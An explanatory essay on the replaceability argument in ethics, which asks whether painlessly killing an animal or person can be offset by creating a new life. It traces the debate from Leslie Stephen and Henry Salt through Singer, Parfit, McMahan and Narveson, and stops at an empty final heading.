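# Can killing be made up for by creating a new life? The replaceability argument, from farm animals to persons

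## What the replaceability argument says

The replaceability argument holds that someone who painlessly kills a being can offset the wrong by creating another, provided the new life is at least as good as the rest of the old one would have been. People first used the argument to defend eating meat. Philosophers have since used it to test theories of value, because a theory that permits killing and replacing a pig may also permit killing and replacing a human being, which very few people can accept.

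The best-known early statement of the argument, which is partly a joke, comes from the British essayist Leslie Stephen. In *Social Rights and Duties* (1896), he wrote that the argument from humanity is the weakest of all the arguments for vegetarianism, since the pig has "a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon". He added that a wholly Jewish world would contain no pigs. Stephen thought the arrangement was good for the pig, because although it dies early, a superior species sees to its comfort, gives it a good sty and feeds it every day. The remark is part of an essay on evolution and ethics, in which he argues that species live by tacit alliances as well as by conflict. People keep sheep and get rid of wolves, and the planet may support more life in total as a result, which he thought anyone but a pessimist would consider a gain. The animal advocate Henry Salt (1896) called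 the argument a hollow fallacy in *The Philosopher and the Pig*.

Stephen assumed without argument that a farm pig's life is good, that the demand for bacon brings pigs into being, and that the good of bringing them into being counts against the loss when someone kills them. The philosopher Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his book *Practical Ethics*, drew out the last assumption and named the argument. On his account, meat eaters cause one animal a loss and make up for it by benefiting the next. Singer found the same thought in two recent food writers, Michael Pollan and Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall. Singer's version differs slightly from Stephen's, in which the same pig receives the benefit and suffers the loss.

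Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, had defended meat eating on simpler grounds in 1789. He argued that we are better off for eating animals and that they are no worse off for being dead. Nicolas Delon's 2016 encyclopedia entry, *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, treats this as an early form of the argument. But Bentham's defense doesn't require replacing the animal, because on his view death does the animal no harm that a new life would need to make up for.

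### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. The animal's life is worth living, and would have gone on being so.
2. The killing causes no pain, fear or distress.
3. A new animal comes into existence because of the killing, and would not exist otherwise.
4. The new animal's life contains at least as much good as the rest of the first animal's life would have contained.
5. The new animal's welfare counts in the moral balance, on equal terms with the welfare that the first animal loses.

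If all five hold, the new life offsets the killing and, other things being equal, the killing is permissible. Somebody who knows pigs and farms could in principle check the first four. The fifth, that the new animal's welfare counts, is an ethical claim, and most of the philosophical dispute starts there.

According to Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, the whole of the new life has to contain at least as much intrinsic good as the *remaining* life of the being that dies. On a real farm, the replacement dies young too. Suppose a pig could have enjoyed eight more years, at one unit of happiness a year, and the farmer kills every pig at the age of one. A single successor then supplies only one of the eight units required, so it takes eight successors, one after another, to make up the difference. The argument therefore suits a continuing practice,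 in which each happy pig is replaced by another, much better than it suits one killing followed by one birth.

The argument's causal premise, which is easy to overlook, is that the killing must make the new life possible. In November 2017 someone shot dead a lynx that had escaped from an animal park in Wales. Ricardo Miguel, in *Against Animal Replaceability*, imagines that a new lynx arrived at the park right afterwards and had a life as good as the one the dead lynx lost. The gain would equal the loss, but the new lynx would not justify the shooting, since it would have arrived anyway and sparing the first lynx would have left two. For a similar reason, as Delon notes, the argument doesn't justify catching wild fish or hunting game that breeds by itself. Nor does it justify killing an old pig if the farmer could have kept it and bred the new one as well.

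Miguel goes further and argues that killing never meets the causal condition. Replacing a killed pig also requires somebody to breed a sow and raise the young, and Miguel holds that the results of a whole sequence of acts are not consequences of any single act within it. If so, the new life has no bearing on whether the killing is permissible. One could object that killing and breeding should be judged together. Miguel replies that nobody can choose a sequence that includes other people's acts, and that even a sequence with good results might contain an impermissible step. The point about other people is fair when a shopper buys bacon and a stranger breeds the next pig, but it is much weaker against a farmer who does both the killing and the breeding and would not do one without the other.

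### Whose welfare counts, and what welfare is

Utilitarians think that we should produce as much welfare as we can, but they disagree about whose welfare counts. On the *total view*, we should maximize the sum of welfare, and it makes no difference whether we do so by benefiting existing beings or by creating new ones. On the *prior-existence view*, we should maximize the welfare only of those beings who exist or will exist whatever we decide. Singer's name for this view is slightly misleading, as McMahan points out, because it suggests that only present beings count. The view also gives full weight to a calf that will be born next spring whatever the farmer does today, but none to a calf that will be born only if the farmer sells its predecessor.

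A small example makes the disagreement exact. A farmer has room for one pig. If the farmer sells pig A for slaughter, A loses 8 units of future happiness. The farmer then uses the empty place to breed pig B, who would never have existed had A stayed, and whose life contains 8 units. (The units are a fiction, of course. Nobody can measure a pig's happiness this way.)

| | Pig A | Pig B | Balance |
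|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | −8 | +8 | 0 |
| Prior-existence view | −8 | outside the sum | −8 |

On the total view, the exchange makes the world no worse. On the prior-existence view it is a loss, however happy B would be. If B's life came to 10 units, the exchange would be a net gain of 2 on the total view but still a loss of 8 on the prior-existence view. Once B exists, however, B's welfare counts on both views, including when the farmer decides whether to kill B.

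Utilitarians also disagree about what welfare consists in. *Hedonistic utilitarianism* counts pleasure and pain as the only things good or bad in themselves, while *preference utilitarianism* counts the satisfaction and frustration of desires instead. Either theory can be combined with the total view or the prior-existence view. The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* describes classical utilitarianism as hedonism combined with the total view.

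Pig A's loss depends on whether we count pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. For a hedonist, A loses 8 units of pleasure whether or not it ever thought about the future. For a preference utilitarian, the loss depends on which of A's desires the killing frustrates, and for some animals there may be none. Singer calls such animals *merely conscious* beings, which feel pleasure and pain but have no idea of themselves as existing over time. Such a being falls asleep expecting nothing of the next day and wakes with no awareness of having existed before. He admits that it is hard to say with confidence which animals fit this description.

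In this debate, a *person* is any self-conscious being that can want its own life to continue, whatever its species or material. McMahan also requires some degree of rationality and autonomy. According to Delon, some animals, such as great apes and cetaceans, may be persons, while some humans, such as fetuses, are not. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer held that merely conscious beings could be replaceable but persons were not.

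### Two readings of the offset

Delon separates two claims that defenders of meat eating often conflate. The benefit reading is that a pig is better off with a short, happy life than with no life at all. The offsetting reading is that killing the pig may well harm it, but the next pig's happiness restores the total happiness in the world.

The two readings depend on different facts. Suppose pig A enjoyed 5 units of happiness before slaughter. On the benefit reading, only those 5 units matter, and A benefited from living even if the farm closes the next day and never breeds pig B. On the offsetting reading, A's 5 units are in the past, and what matters is whether B's 8 units make up for the 8 that A lost by being killed. Stephen used both ideas within a page, the benefit reading in the pig's good bargain and something close to the offsetting reading in his remark about more life on the planet.

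Salt had the benefit reading in view in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* when he mocked the idea that breeding cattle for slaughter gives them "the boon of life". McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, grants that coming into existence with a good life can be good for an animal. He denies that it can be *better* for the animal than never existing, because there is nobody for whom never existing would have been worse. Timing is also a problem for the benefit reading, because by the time the farmer is about to kill the pig, the pig exists and has an interest in going on living. The fact that the farmer gave it life is then irrelevant. Otherwise parents could justify killing their children on the grounds that they had given them life.

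R. M. Hare, Singer's teacher at Oxford, took the opposite side. In the passages Delon quotes, Hare holds that a happy life, even a short one, is better for an animal than no life, and says he would prefer the life of a trout on a small English fish farm to nonexistence. But Hare was choosing in advance between a whole life and none. A farmer deciding whether to slaughter a pig is choosing between the pig dying today and the same pig being alive next year, and a preference for a trout's life over nonexistence does not settle that choice.

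A narrower form of the benefit reading has come back recently. In *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, Karri Heikkinen (2025) examines the philosopher Abelard Podgorski's defence, which covers only people who buy meat. Podgorski argues that the animal in the shop is already dead, so a purchase affects only whether farmers breed more animals. Those animals will either have short lives or never exist, so they have no complaint against the shopper as long as their lives are worth living. They do have a complaint against the farmer, who could breed them and then let them live. Podgorski grants that animals have the same moral status as humans and that death harms them. He does not think a new animal can offset that harm, so a person could accept his argument and still think replaceability false. Heikkinen rejects the defence, partly because of what it would permit if the animals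 were human.

Later writers on replaceability use the offsetting reading. McMahan's definition and Miguel's premises both involve weighing one individual's remaining life against another's whole life. Heikkinen likewise reserves the name "replaceability argument" for the utilitarian version, in which new happy animals make the outcome better from an impersonal standpoint.

### Good lives only, and the killing only

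The argument cannot justify factory farming, because it assumes that the animals' lives are worth living. Singer writes that crowding and confinement in modern factory farms seem to make the animals' lives more of a burden to them than a benefit. Pollan and Fearnley-Whittingstall agree, and they tell their readers to avoid factory-farmed products. Suppose that a pig's whole life in a crowded shed has a value of −5. An early death may spare the pig some suffering, but breeding another pig to replace it adds another −5, which makes things worse instead of making up for the loss. The argument can therefore justify little of the present meat trade, since most meat eaten in economically developed societies comes from factory farms, as McMahan observes in *Eating meat*.

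Gentler farms do not automatically meet the premises either. Delon notes that many still separate mothers from their young, castrate animals, dock their tails, and send them to slaughterhouses whose conditions the farmers do not control. In the ideal version that McMahan's 2008 essay describes, the animals would be at least as well off as their wild counterparts and would live a considerable part of their natural span before a painless death. It would also have to be true that far fewer good lives would exist without the practice. Such farms are possible, but their meat would probably be a luxury.

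Philosophers who discuss replaceability mostly stipulate that the pig is happy and its death painless. They hold everything else fixed, including the distress of other animals, the farmer's fondness for the pig, the diner's pleasure, and the effects on land and climate. Hare supposed the animals happy because otherwise the argument about killing gets mixed up with the argument about suffering. If the only objection to a killing is that it distressed the pig or the herd, a gentler method would remove that objection but leave open whether the killing itself is wrong.

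When the victims are human, we have to set aside much more grief and fear. Bentham thought that the main reason against murder is the terror it spreads among other people, which animals do not feel. On that account, there would be little reason against secretly murdering someone whom nobody missed. Holding grief and fear fixed lets us ask whether the victim's own loss is a wrong, and whether another person's happiness could make up for it.

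## The total view: anyone can be replaced

On the total view, another person's happiness can make up for the victim's loss, because only the sum of welfare counts. Allegri (2025), in *Peter Singer’s Animal Ethics*, imagines a farmer with ten hens, each enjoying 10 units of happiness. The farmer eats three, lowering the total from 100 to 70, and then raises three more that live just as well, bringing it back to 100. The sum works the same way for people. If somebody secretly and painlessly killed three of ten hermits and brought up three equally happy hermits in their place, the total would also return to 100.

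In practice, people are much harder to replace than hens. Delon mentions the richness of their lives and the many side effects of killing them. Raising a person also takes about twenty years and much work by others. But on the total view, a large enough gain could outweigh all of this. According to Delon, the philosopher Gary Varner accepts that even persons are replaceable. Delon says Singer has accepted this too since 2014, when he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek discussed the problem as hedonistic utilitarians in *The Point of View of the Universe*. McMahan finds their discussion brief and inconclusive.

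Singer at first rejected the replaceability argument. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he agreed with Salt that it is nonsense to compare existing with never existing. Salt wrote that somebody who already exists can be glad of it, but nobody can argue "as if from the abyss of the non-existent". According to Delon, Singer changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*, under the influence of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit.

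### Reasons to count new lives

Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive this year will have a genetic defect, suffer for a year or two and then die. Almost everyone would think it wrong for them to conceive. But no child is better off if they don't, so Salt's ban on comparing existence with nonexistence would rule out this judgment too. Singer argues, in a passage that McMahan quotes, that if we do something bad by knowingly creating a miserable being, it is hard to explain why we don't do something good by knowingly creating a happy one. He and Jim Mason later wrote that sound explanations of the difference "are extraordinarily difficult to find".

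One common explanation appeals to complaints. A miserable child would have a complaint against its parents, whereas a happy child who is never conceived doesn't exist to complain. This explains why couples who decide against having children wrong nobody. It doesn't explain why a happy child would add nothing good to the world, since an act, such as giving an unexpected gift, can be good even when nobody could have complained if it hadn't been done. Singer's argument therefore supports the idea that creating a happy being is good, but it doesn't establish how good. Someone could accept it and still hold that a new being's happiness counts for a tenth as much as its misery, or as the happiness of someone who already exists. The total view requires all of these to count equally.

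Parfit's case of two women involves people who might have existed but never do. The first woman is three months pregnant, and her doctor tells her that the fetus has a defect that will make the child's life considerably worse, though still worth living. A pill without side effects would cure it, but she doesn't take it. The second woman has not yet conceived. Her doctor tells her that, because of a temporary condition she has, any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, which in this case can't be cured. If she waits three months, her child will be healthy, but she doesn't wait.

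Parfit and Singer think the two women act equally wrongly, but only the first woman made her child worse off. If the second woman had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and her daughter would never have existed. The daughter's life is worth living, so her mother didn't harm her by having her. If the second woman still acted wrongly, the reason must involve the healthier child she could have had instead.

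If a life with the defect contains 40 units of welfare and a life without it contains 60, then on the total view both women bring about a loss of 20. On the prior-existence view, only the first woman does, because whether either of the second woman's possible children will exist depends on her decision.

Some readers are unsure what to think about the two women, so Singer adds a choice about climate policy, adapted from another of Parfit's examples. Under "Business as Usual", we keep using the cheapest energy. We, our children and perhaps our grandchildren live well. People in later centuries live much worse, but their lives are still worth living. Under "Sustainability", we quickly give up fossil fuels, travel less and eat less meat. The next generations are slightly worse off, but people are much better off for many centuries after that. The policy also affects who is born, because new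 industries grow up in different places, so people meet different partners and have different children.

We could therefore leave the people of the twenty-third century a document explaining that they would never have existed if we had chosen Sustainability. On the prior-existence view, this would be a complete defense, since Business as Usual is best for everyone who exists now or will exist whatever we choose. Singer still thinks Business as Usual is plainly wrong. To explain why, we have to compare the lives people will lead under it with the lives *other* people would have led under Sustainability, which is the kind of comparison Salt wanted to forbid.

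### The same-number objection

McMahan replies that Parfit's cases don't bear directly on replacement. The second woman will have one child whether she waits or not, and she is choosing which child it will be. Parfit called this a Same Number Choice, because the same number of people exist in every outcome. Killing and replacing someone is a Different Number Choice, because only one of the options creates a person.

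A farm can hide the difference, since the farmer has one pig in the pen either way. But if the farmer spares pig A, only one pig ever lives, and if the farmer kills A and breeds B, two do. (A real climate policy would change the number of people as well as their identities. Singer's argument, however, relies on how well the later people live and not on how many of them there are.)

McMahan shows why the number matters with two comparisons. In each, we can either help someone who exists or affect who comes into existence, and the years of good life at stake are equal.

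| | Helping someone who exists | Affecting who comes to exist | Years at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | Save a 60-year-old, who will then live to 80 | Create someone who will live to 80 instead of someone else who would live to 60 | 20 |
| Different number | Save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80 | Create someone who will live to 60 instead of no one | 60 |

Parfit thought the two reasons in the first row were equally strong, and some people will agree. In the second row, McMahan finds it hard to believe that the reason to create someone is as strong as the reason to save the 20-year-old's life, and he adds that Parfit never claimed it was. Parfit also did not infer from his judgments about Same Number Choices that we have any reason to create a happy person rather than no one.

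The objection is correct about Parfit's cases. They show that when somebody will exist in any case, it matters how well off that person will be, even if our choice determines who it is. One can accept this and deny that there is any reason to add people, just as one can think that a host should feed the guests well, whoever turns up, without thinking that the host should invite more. Leslie Francis raised a related doubt in a comment published beneath Singer's chapter. Francis argued that an unsustainable policy troubles us because later people will live badly, and that it doesn't help to say that bringing extra people into existence has intrinsic value.

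However, Singer's argument from miserable lives survives, because it compares creating a child with creating no child and so already concerned different numbers of people. McMahan believes that we have a moral reason to create a happy individual rather than no one, though he thinks it weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who already has an interest in it. But the total view lacks support for the claim that the two reasons are *equally* strong. Without that claim, a new life need not make up for a lost one, even if it is as good as the rest of the lost life would have been.

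A defender of the total view could object that the 20-year-old has plans, friends and a strong wish to go on living, which may affect our judgment even if we try to set them aside. Suppose instead that we can either save a mouse, which would then live for another year, or breed a new mouse that will live for a year. The reason to save the existing mouse seems only slightly stronger than the reason to breed a new one, if it is stronger at all. McMahan's contrast is therefore good evidence against the claim that *anyone* can be replaced, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a mouse can. He is still right that Parfit's cases don't establish even the claim about mice.

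### Beings as receptacles

On the total view, Singer says, sentient beings are like receptacles for something valuable, such as a precious liquid. If one receptacle breaks, it doesn't matter if somebody can transfer the contents to another without spilling any. The valuable thing is pleasure, and the animal matters because there can be no pleasure without somebody to feel it.

The American philosopher Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, made this into an objection. In a passage quoted in The Personalist Project's *Are we all equal, i.e. equally worthless?*, he compares us to a cup that holds sweet or bitter liquids. The sweeter the liquid, the better, but the cup itself has no value. Regan thought that utilitarians see people and animals like this cup, as having no value of their own and therefore no *equal* value. On his own view, every individual whose life can go well or badly for it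 has a value that does not depend on how pleasant that life is. Killing a happy hermit would then destroy something that creating a second one could not restore.

It makes little difference whether the total counts satisfied desires or pleasures. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whom Allegri quotes, objects that utilitarians treat a person as a location where good and bad experiences happen, when in fact those experiences are good or bad *for* the person. If a person is only a location, another person can take their place, including one who will develop a desire to live and have it satisfied.

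Singer warns against taking the image too seriously. We can pour a liquid from one jug to another, but pleasure cannot exist apart from a conscious being, so even on the total view sentient beings are not merely receptacles. Wilson (2006), in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, goes further and argues that pleasures are states of individuals, so valuing a pleasure means valuing the individual who has it. Both are right that happiness always belongs to someone, but this doesn't answer Regan's worry about replacement, because on the total view it doesn't matter whose it is. The hermit's happiness can't be transferred to somebody else, but if it ends and somebody else's equal happiness begins, the total stays the same.

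Chappell gives a more careful defense in *Value Receptacles*. He imagines Connie, a consequentialist with two poison victims in front of her and enough antivenom for one. Saving either would do the same amount of good, so Connie feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with the critics that this is a serious moral mistake, because Connie values only the total and treats each victim as a means to it.

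But a utilitarian need not think like Connie. On Chappell's version of the theory, the two victims' welfare consists of two distinct goods of equal weight, and someone who sees this will feel torn between them. Even if one person's gain outweighs another's loss, the loss remains a reason for regret, for the sake of the person who suffered it, whereas someone who spends five dollars to get ten has nothing comparable to regret.

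This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must have contempt for individuals. But it doesn't help the hermit, because it changes how the killer should feel about the killing and leaves open whether the killing is right. Chappell acknowledges that critics may still think utilitarianism is wrong about how to act. He also admits a difficulty with merely possible people. We can't care about a particular child who never exists, so our concern for new lives has to be partly impersonal. He leaves open whether we should benefit actual people rather than create new and happier ones.

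Chappell does suggest one change that would affect the verdict. A utilitarian could hold that death is bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans and projects, in addition to preventing future happiness. If the hermit has 60 units of happiness ahead and cutting short his life's work has a disvalue of 15, a successor with 65 units would no longer make up for his death, but one with 80 would. The change means that a person's replacement must have more happiness, but it doesn't make replacement impossible, and it doesn't protect an animal that has no plans.

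### Mice and puppies

Singer reasons that if it is good to create happy beings, it is presumably good to have as many of them as the planet can hold. Mice are small and eat little, so unless people are worth far more than mice, we should get rid of almost all human beings to make room for a much larger number of happy mice.

Strictly, the total view asks for the most happiness, which isn't the same as the most mice. Past a certain point, each extra mouse would crowd the others and take away more happiness than it added. Whether mice should replace us at all depends on how much happiness each species gets from the same resources. Suppose that the land that feeds one person could feed 200 mice. If a year in a mouse's life contains a hundredth as much happiness as a year in a person's, the mice produce twice as much as the person and should have the land. If it contains a thousandth as much,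 they produce only a fifth as much, and the person should stay. Nobody knows the true figure, and on the total view the survival of the human population would depend on it. (The same comparison would apply to artificial minds, if they could be happy at a lower cost than either.)

Singer points out that people who want to defend meat can't rely on John Stuart Mill's view that some human pleasures are better in kind than anything an animal enjoys, even if others use it to try to avoid this conclusion. If happy people are better than happy mice, they are presumably also better than happy pigs. Except on some land fit only for pasture, the earth can support more people on plants than on meat, so anyone who wants more happy people should want fewer farm animals.

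In 1979 the philosopher Michael Lockwood described a family that has its puppy painlessly killed before each holiday and gets a new one on returning. Suppose a dog would normally live for twelve years and the family goes away once a year. Over twelve years, twelve puppies then live for a year each, and the total happiness is about the same as if one dog had lived for all twelve. It may well be higher, if dogs are happiest when young and the one dog would have spent every holiday miserable in a kennel. The total view would then imply that the family should do this, provided that each new puppy would not otherwise have existed and that nobody else was worse off.

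Most people find this much worse than the farm case, though the calculation is similar. Part of the reason is that the family gains little. We tend to think that killing an animal requires a weighty justification, and that convenience on holiday isn't enough. But on the total view, the next puppy makes up for the loss, so the killing needs no further justification and saving the kennel fee is reason enough.

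A defender of the total view can point to the children's distress, or to the risk that they will grow up callous. In a dialogue he wrote for J. M. Coetzee's *The Lives of Animals*, Singer discusses a similar case with his daughter. He asks her what would be wrong with painlessly killing the family dog, Max, if a puppy took his place, and says that the family's distress would only be a side effect of the killing. The advocacy group United Poultry Concerns objects in *Can Killing an Animal Be Compensated For* that this makes Max himself a side effect of his own death, and leaves out the betrayal of an animal that trusted the people who killed him.

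Singer's remark is still useful because it isolates what the total view has to deny. If the children were too young to notice the exchange, it would still seem wrong to many people, and the total view could no longer explain why. A defender would answer that we can't imagine a family doing this without also imagining it as cold or cruel. That may be true, and it makes the puppy case weaker evidence than it first appears. But anyone could explain our reaction to almost any unwelcome case this way, so the answer is weak on its own.

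### Everyday rules of respect

R. M. Hare accepted the total view but thought that ordinary people should seldom reason by it. Delon (2020), in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, explains how Hare, and later Varner, combined these positions. At the *critical* level, the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple rules and feel guilty when they break them, because they would often get it wrong if they tried to calculate every time. We use the critical level in calmer moments to choose and revise the rules.

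Replaceability belongs to the critical level, where Hare held that raising happy animals and killing them for food can be best overall, especially where crops won't grow. Delon observes elsewhere that this makes the practice *required*, not merely permissible, when it produces the most welfare. The intuitive rules include a strong prohibition on harming persons, because cases where killing someone would really be best are very rare. For animals, Varner proposes rules against unnecessary killing and in favor of respecting their interests, and he thinks these rules leave room for humane ranching.

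These rules protect persons in ordinary life, but only because humans have limited knowledge and poor judgment. Hare described an imaginary "archangel" who has no such limits and always knows which act would produce the most welfare. The archangel would not need the rules and would replace a person whenever doing so was best overall.

Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, argued that the two levels don't fit together in one mind. Respecting an animal means seeing it as valuable in itself, and he thought this attitude would be unstable in someone who also regarded that attitude as a device for maximizing welfare. Hare had anticipated the objection in 1981, when he compared the moral thinker to a commander in battle, who can think about tactics, the overall aim and the principles of the trade all at once. The philosopher Dale Miller defends the more modest view that people can alternate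 between the two ways of thinking without holding both at once.

Delon grants that our ordinary attitudes may be more resilient than Williams supposed, but doubts that people can respect animals while regarding them as replaceable. He cites an experiment in which people given dried beef attributed less of a mind to cows than people given dried nuts. In another, participants thought tree kangaroos less sentient when told that people ate them. Neither experiment tested belief in replaceability, so the evidence is indirect. But it suggests that people who see an animal as food tend to think less of it, which would make a rule of respecting animals harder to follow.

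Varner's own view of pets strengthens Delon's case. Varner thinks that loving an animal requires not thinking of it as replaceable, and that pet owners do better not to think of their pets that way. Under his rules, Lockwood's family would therefore be acting wrongly, but a rancher could slaughter bison. Delon asks why we need a different rule for the bison. He grants that a rancher might care about each animal for its own sake and sincerely believe that a painless death violates no important interest. He finds this much less likely among shoppers, who have no relationship with the animals they eat. If he is right, a total utilitarian has good reason not to teach people that animals are replaceable, even if they are.

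## The prior-existence view: no one can be replaced

Henry Salt thought the pig's bargain was a sham, because no pig had existed beforehand to make it. His *The Philosopher and the Pig* (December 1896) answered Stephen and D. G. Ritchie, a philosopher who had asked whether a vegetarian world would contain any well-kept sheep or cattle. In it, the pig tells the philosopher that nobody consulted it before it was born, and adds, "nor did I purchase life on condition of my own butchery". Salt compared the philosophers to the Inquisitors, who tortured people in this world to save their souls in the next. In his view, both excused what they did to a living creature by appealing to some other existence.

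In *The Logic of Vegetarianism*, Salt turned the point into a dialogue. A "Sophist" says that without the demand for pork there would be no pig, and a "Vegetarian" asks whether the pig would be any the worse for that. The Vegetarian explains that existence may be pleasant or unpleasant, but nonexistence is neither, because "it is nothing at all". Being born therefore can't be an advantage, although once an animal is alive we can compare the good and the bad in its life. The Vegetarian adds that the Sophist's reasoning would equally excuse slavery or cannibalism if someone had bred the victims for the purpose. In *Salt of the Earth*, a review of a Salt anthology, Singer (1990) called the dialogue the first serious discussion of the replaceability argument.

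Salt's favorite illustration came from an 1883 debate in Parliament, in which Sir Herbert Maxwell defended pigeon shooting by asking an opponent to imagine being a blue-rock pigeon and to choose between a short, happy life with a violent end and no life at all. W. E. Forster replied that this was difficult to imagine, since the pigeon had not yet been born. Salt (1928) was still telling the story in *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, a letter to *The Spectator*, where he added that there is "no such thing as a non-existent animal". In an essay in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914), he had already given the reasoning he opposed its lasting name, the "logic of the larder".

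Salt's point is a good answer to the claim that the pig gains by the arrangement, but it doesn't refute the offsetting reading. A total utilitarian can agree that pig B would have lost nothing by never existing and still think the world is better with B's happiness in it. Ruling that out requires the further premise that happiness makes the world better only by making it better *for* somebody.

### Better for whom?

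Narveson (1967) supplied this premise in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, where he answered the objection that utilitarians must want people to have as many happy children as possible. He took utilitarians to want everyone to be as happy as possible, meaning that *if* somebody exists, that person should be as happy as possible. Having no children does not violate this. He also held that whenever we have a duty, we must be able to say on whose account we have it.

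Narveson imagined a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of very happy Martians will soon join them. If a thousand Fervians have 1 unit of happiness each and five hundred Martians have 4, the average goes up from 1 to 2. But no Fervian is happier. The king has only changed the group he is averaging. We make the same mistake, he thinks, when we say a happy baby increases the general happiness. The neighbors are as happy as they were, and the baby is not happier than it was before it was born, since there was no baby then.

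In 1973 he put the idea into a slogan: we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) calls this the "intuition of neutrality". He shares it and thinks it is our most common intuition.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, though he admitted that he wouldn't know how to argue with somebody who disagreed. Narveson replied that there was nothing to argue about, because preferring one population size to another is a matter of taste. He pointed out that we have a duty to keep our promises but no duty to make as many as possible so that we can keep them. The comparison explains his view well, but it won't persuade Smart, who could insist that an empty planet lacks something if a million people could have been happy there, even though somebody who makes no promises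 has left nothing undone.

In *Killing Happy Animals*, Višak (2013) applied this way of thinking to farm animals. She was responding to the complaint, familiar from Regan's image of the cup, that utilitarians value sentient beings for the happiness they contribute, when happiness matters because it is good for those beings. Her utilitarianism is concerned with harms and benefits to individuals rather than with welfare as an abstract quantity. In a later essay in *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, summarized in Sebo's review of the book, she argued that replaceability follows only from an impersonal utilitarianism, which utilitarians can and should reject. Shelly Kagan, writing in the same volume, thought utilitarians should keep the total view and accept that mere animals are replaceable.

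The argument against replacement then runs as follows.

1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody.
2. Never existing is neither better nor worse for anyone.
3. If the farmer spares hen A and therefore never breeds hen B, the absence of B is not worse for anyone.
4. Killing A is worse for A.
5. So B's happiness cannot make up for A's loss.

Most of the dispute is about the first two premises. Total utilitarians deny the first. Some philosophers deny the second, which matters a good deal when the new life would be bad.

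### Whom the view protects

The farmer in the earlier example eats three of ten hens and raises three more. The dead hens lose 30 units of happiness between them, and on the prior-existence view that loss remains, however happy the new hens are. The same is true of the three hermits. The argument doesn't depend on self-consciousness, so it applies whether or not a hen has any idea of itself as existing over time.

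The prior-existence view does not depend on what welfare consists in. McMahan observes that a hedonist who cares only about effects that are better or worse for individuals can deny that persons are replaceable, just as a preference utilitarian can. He therefore thinks that Singer's later conversion to hedonism did not change what Singer could consistently hold about replacing persons.

One limit of this protection is that it applies only if a hen loses something by dying. In the volume that Sebo reviews, Christopher Belshaw argues that death harms only beings with desires that aren't conditional on their being alive, such as a wish to finish a book, and that cows have none. Ben Bradley rejects both claims. If Belshaw were right, and hens were like cows, painlessly killing a hen would cause no loss for another hen to make up for.

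The gains of other existing beings can also outweigh the hen's loss, since the view is still a form of utilitarianism. If a hen loses 10 units and thirty diners each get half a unit more from eating it than they would have got from beans, the killing produces a net gain of 5. A human being usually has much more to lose, so the gains to others would have to be much larger. The view therefore usually protects humans more than hens, even though it treats neither as replaceable.

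Dairy farming shows another limit. Višak points out that a cow has to give birth every year to give milk, so the calf that could replace an old cow already exists, and the farmer will kill it if it doesn't replace her. The calf's future therefore counts as much as the cow's. If the farm really has room for only one of them, the farmer is choosing between two existing animals, and the prior-existence view gives the cow no special protection.

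Despite its name, the view also covers future beings who will exist whatever we decide, so McMahan prefers to call it "narrow individual-affecting". The same animal can therefore count in one decision and not in another. Suppose a landowner is deciding whether to fence off a quarry, and a neighbor is deciding whether to breed the ewes that graze beside it. If the neighbor will breed the ewes with or without a fence, the lambs' possible injuries count in full in the landowner's decision. But the happiness the lambs would enjoy gives the neighbor no reason to breed the ewes.

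### The miserable child

The prior-existence view has most difficulty with a couple who know that any child of theirs would suffer and die. It implies that they do nothing bad by conceiving. Singer, in his review, was sure that Salt, who campaigned all his life against cruelty, would have rejected this conclusion. McMahan gives it as one of his reasons for rejecting the view.

The difficulty comes from the second premise. If never existing is neither better nor worse for anyone, it wouldn't have been better for this child. Once the child is born, its pain counts in full and its parents must relieve it if they can. But even if nothing can relieve it, they had no reason, for the child's sake, to avoid the pregnancy. The same is true of animals. Suppose a breeder could produce a kind of hen whose joints would hurt all its life, however well anyone cared for it. On the strict view, killing one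 happy hen to save a little money would be wrong, but the hens' own welfare would be no reason against hatching ten thousand with painful joints.

Most people who like Narveson's slogan don't want to go this far. They want a bad life to count against creating someone, but don't want a good life to count in favor. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, and *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with formulating it first. The table shows how much a new life weighs, on its own account, when we decide whether to create it.

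| Welfare in the new life | Total view | Strict prior-existence view | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| −50 | −50 | 0 | −50 |

The asymmetry would still prevent replacement. A happy new hen adds nothing that could make up for the dead one, and a miserable new hen makes things worse. It is hard to explain why good and bad lives should count so differently.

Narveson tried to derive the difference from the logic of duties. He argued that we break a duty only if there is somebody we have failed. If Jones has no son, he isn't failing to make his son happy. But if the Smiths have a child in incurable pain, there is somebody whose suffering they could have prevented. So having no children never breaks a duty to make people happy, but having a child can break a duty to prevent misery.

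He noticed an awkward consequence of this. If we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having any child we knew would be less happy than that, and we can foresee that a great many children would be. He concluded that there is probably no such duty. He could keep a weaker duty not to take happiness away from anyone, which is enough for the hen's case, but then he would no longer be asking us to maximize happiness, even for those who exist.

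Another explanation appeals to complaints. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a woman called Eve, who would be happy for sixty years, without affecting anybody else. Eve can't complain if you don't press the button but, as with the unexpected gift, her happiness might still have been good. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer writes that no attempt to defend the asymmetry succeeds, and that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

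### Conditional reasons

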